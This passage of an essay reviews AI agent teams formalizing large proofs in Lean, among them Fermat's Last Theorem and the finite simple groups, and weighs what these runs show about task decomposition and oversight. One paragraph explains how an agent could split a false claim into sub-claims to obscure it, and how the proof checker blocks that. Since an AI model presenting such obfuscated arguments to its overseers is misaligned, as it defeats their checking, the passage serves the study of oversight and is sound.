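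Prove2Me keeps each statement separate from its proof. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a theorem by Hao Huang. Suppose someone marks more than half the corners of an n-dimensional cube. Huang proved that at least one marked corner must have √n or more marked neighbours. On an ordinary cube with five marked corners, some marked corner has at least two. The proof combines three facts about eigenvalues, numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space:

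- A particular matrix that represents the whole cube has √n as half of its eigenvalues and −√n as the other half.
- If fewer than half of the rows are deleted, along with the matching columns, the largest remaining eigenvalue is still at least √n.
- Some marked corner has at least as many marked neighbours as that eigenvalue.

An agent can write a "proof-sketch" that assumes these facts and derives the theorem from them. Lean accepts the sketch only if the theorem follows from the facts. Each fact then becomes an open task, and another agent can prove it without knowing what it is for. Once all the facts are proved, the platform marks the theorem as proved.

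This is a decomposition tree in which Lean checks the argument for gaps, a job that Ought's judges did badly. Lean does not compile a proof sketch with a gap like the one the judges missed in the argument about the banned film.

The finished proof contains about 29,500 theorems, and the agents produced roughly six billion output tokens, or about 200,000 per theorem, including planning, reviews and failed attempts. By comparison, Ought sometimes limited each node to 400 characters in and out. The pieces were small only relative to the whole proof; one agent closed a hard step with a single proof of 7,300 lines.

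The agents weren't isolated either. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that one agent checked a colleague's estimate of "days" for a lemma and found that the proof needed another major theorem, which the project expected to take months. Another agent had expected a step to take weeks, but a 7,300-line proof settled it in a little over two hours, mostly because the agent had already proved the difficult part in another form a few days earlier. A third agent had treated a statement as a fairly large obstacle until a reviewer pointed out that it followed in a few lines from two lemmas already on the platform.

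Byrnes thought engineers could make unplanned connections like these only if their knowledge overlapped. A worker who saw only one question would have missed all three. The Fermat project is therefore good evidence for teams whose members can read almost everything the others write, but much weaker evidence for trees with strict context limits.

People contributed little during the run. Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher whose group built Prove2Me, occasionally set priorities, for example by asking the agents to finish a theorem by Mazur soon. Nobody on the team wrote any mathematics or Lean beyond the one-line statement of the goal.

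### A thousand agents, and a larger proof

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how Anthropic later repeated the project with 1,000 agents and a newer model. This time the agents worked without Prove2Me and without a researcher giving directions. One lead agent was told to divide the work among 999 helpers. The agents shared their code through Git, a system for tracking changes, and used an ordinary database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work.

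DAPLab (2026), the Columbia laboratory behind Prove2Me, had described the first run as evidence that an agent's environment matters as much as its model. The rerun complicates this, because the agents succeeded with general-purpose tools. But they also started with 59 intermediate statements to aim for and 47 lemmas from the earlier proof. The stronger model, the larger team and these materials could each explain part of the improvement.

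The largest formal proof so far concerns the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof spans more than 500 articles. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of agents to formalize it.

| | Fermat, first run | Fermat, rerun | Finite simple groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 | Dozens |
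| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours | 24 days |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million | 43.1 million |
| Starting material | Published proof and existing Lean libraries | 60 statements including the goal, a one-sentence outline, 47 proved lemmas | About 15,000 published pages and a blueprint |
| Direction from people | Occasional priorities | None, apart from automatic reminders of the time left | Engineers and mathematicians directed the agents |

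Axiom's project relied more on people. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues credit 31 contributors and publish the blueprint that the agents received at the start. The Chinese business news site 虎嗅网 reports in *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) that the system split the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks. Each task averaged more than 100,000 lines of Lean, so most of the detailed splitting must have happened inside the tasks.

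Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $40 per million output tokens. At that price, the first Fermat run's output would have cost roughly $240,000, and the rerun's, with a third as many tokens, roughly $80,000. Input tokens would add to both figures.

Smaller projects can be much cheaper. Six agents on two consumer subscriptions, which Chen and colleagues price at $400, formalized a textbook in 151,000 lines. An earlier swarm used 30,000 agents and about $100,000 to formalize another textbook in 130,000 lines. The two prices weren't calculated on the same basis, and Chen and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of their platform from the effect of better models.

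These results are encouraging for the bet's competitiveness claim. People had expected the formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem to take years, and no single session could hold a proof of that size. But companies have more reason to write about projects that worked, and nobody has counted the large agent projects that people abandoned.

### What the checker and the human proof contributed

Lean, a proof checker, removes the problem of compounding errors that made deep trees look hopeless for Ought. 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, describes FormaTheoria, a system developed by a team mostly from Tsinghua University that had formalized part of the finite simple groups proof by August 2026. The longest chain of dependent results in the formalization has 458 levels. If each level had an independent 99% chance of being right, the whole chain would be right only about 1% of the time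 (0.99^458 ≈ 0.01). Because Lean checks each proof, a mistake delays the project but does not pass unnoticed into the next level.

It also makes obfuscated arguments less effective. An agent could split a false claim F into "A is true" and "A implies F", and Lean would accept the split because the two together imply F. But one of them is false, so nobody can prove it, and F stays open even if the honest side never finds the flaw. The team may still waste a lot of work on the false half, so the Fermat agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. On the last day, one reviewer passed a false lemma, and another agent found a counterexample by computing a case that the reviewer had only reasoned about.

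A checker can't verify that a formal statement means what its author intended. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of proved statements were faithful to the original mathematics. On Prove2Me, a person must therefore approve the goal, the definitions and the main milestones of each project. An agent that has not seen the source translates the Lean code back into ordinary mathematics, and the person compares the translation with the source. People still have to supervise, but this is far less work than reading 13 million lines. Most of the questions that alignment researchers care about, such as whether a company's strategy is wise or whether a film critic was being ironic, have no checker at all.

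The agents also began with an argument that already worked. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, said we learn nothing about mathematics from the achievement, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Huang's theorem shows how much an existing argument can help. The conjecture it settled had been open for nearly thirty years, although anyone was free to split it up. Once Huang's proof was available, strangers could work on its parts separately. For the bet's ability claim, the projects show that agents can fill in a decomposition on a huge scale, but they show much less about whether agents can find one.

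The finite simple groups project is a partial exception. The agents' work exposed 34 places where the formal proof had to depart noticeably from the published record. The most serious involved the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where a published argument failed and the project took another route, which included a new result in group theory. This part of the human decomposition therefore had to be replaced. But Axiom consulted experts on the original proof, and the repair was one part of a plan whose outline mathematicians had worked out over decades.

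### Work without a checker

Anthropic has also tried teams on less well-defined work. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), swarms of agents had 12 hours to make a text-based fantasy game. Some swarms had assigned roles, some had a chief executive, and some organised themselves. All the games were bad. They had baffling interfaces and didn't run at a playable speed.

The older models often changed the same files in conflicting ways and then abandoned the changes. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, two newer models, avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 shared code extensively and still got most of it into the game. These results fit the 2025 prediction well, although Anthropic blamed the models' poor taste as well as their coordination. Every swarm had between 10 and 80 agents, so the results don't show whether one agent would have made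 a better game.

Copies of a model also tend to make the same choices. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of the code the same name. That is harmless, but if as many agents made the same mistake, a vote among them would not catch it.

The most direct evidence about hiding context comes from another Anthropic experiment. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, while facts that only one of them knew showed that the other was better. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running the other models did so only 17 to 36% of the time, worse than chance.

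*Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) reviews research that attributes such failures to agents' poor understanding of what information other agents need. Meiklejohn writes that better prompts don't fix this and that the solutions have to be structural. Prove2Me is one such solution, because a formal statement has to contain everything needed to prove it. Hiring decisions have no equivalent of a formal statement, but a coordinator could at least ask each agent for the facts that only it has. Anthropic's groups only discussed the choice and voted, so a well-designed tree might score higher with the same facts.
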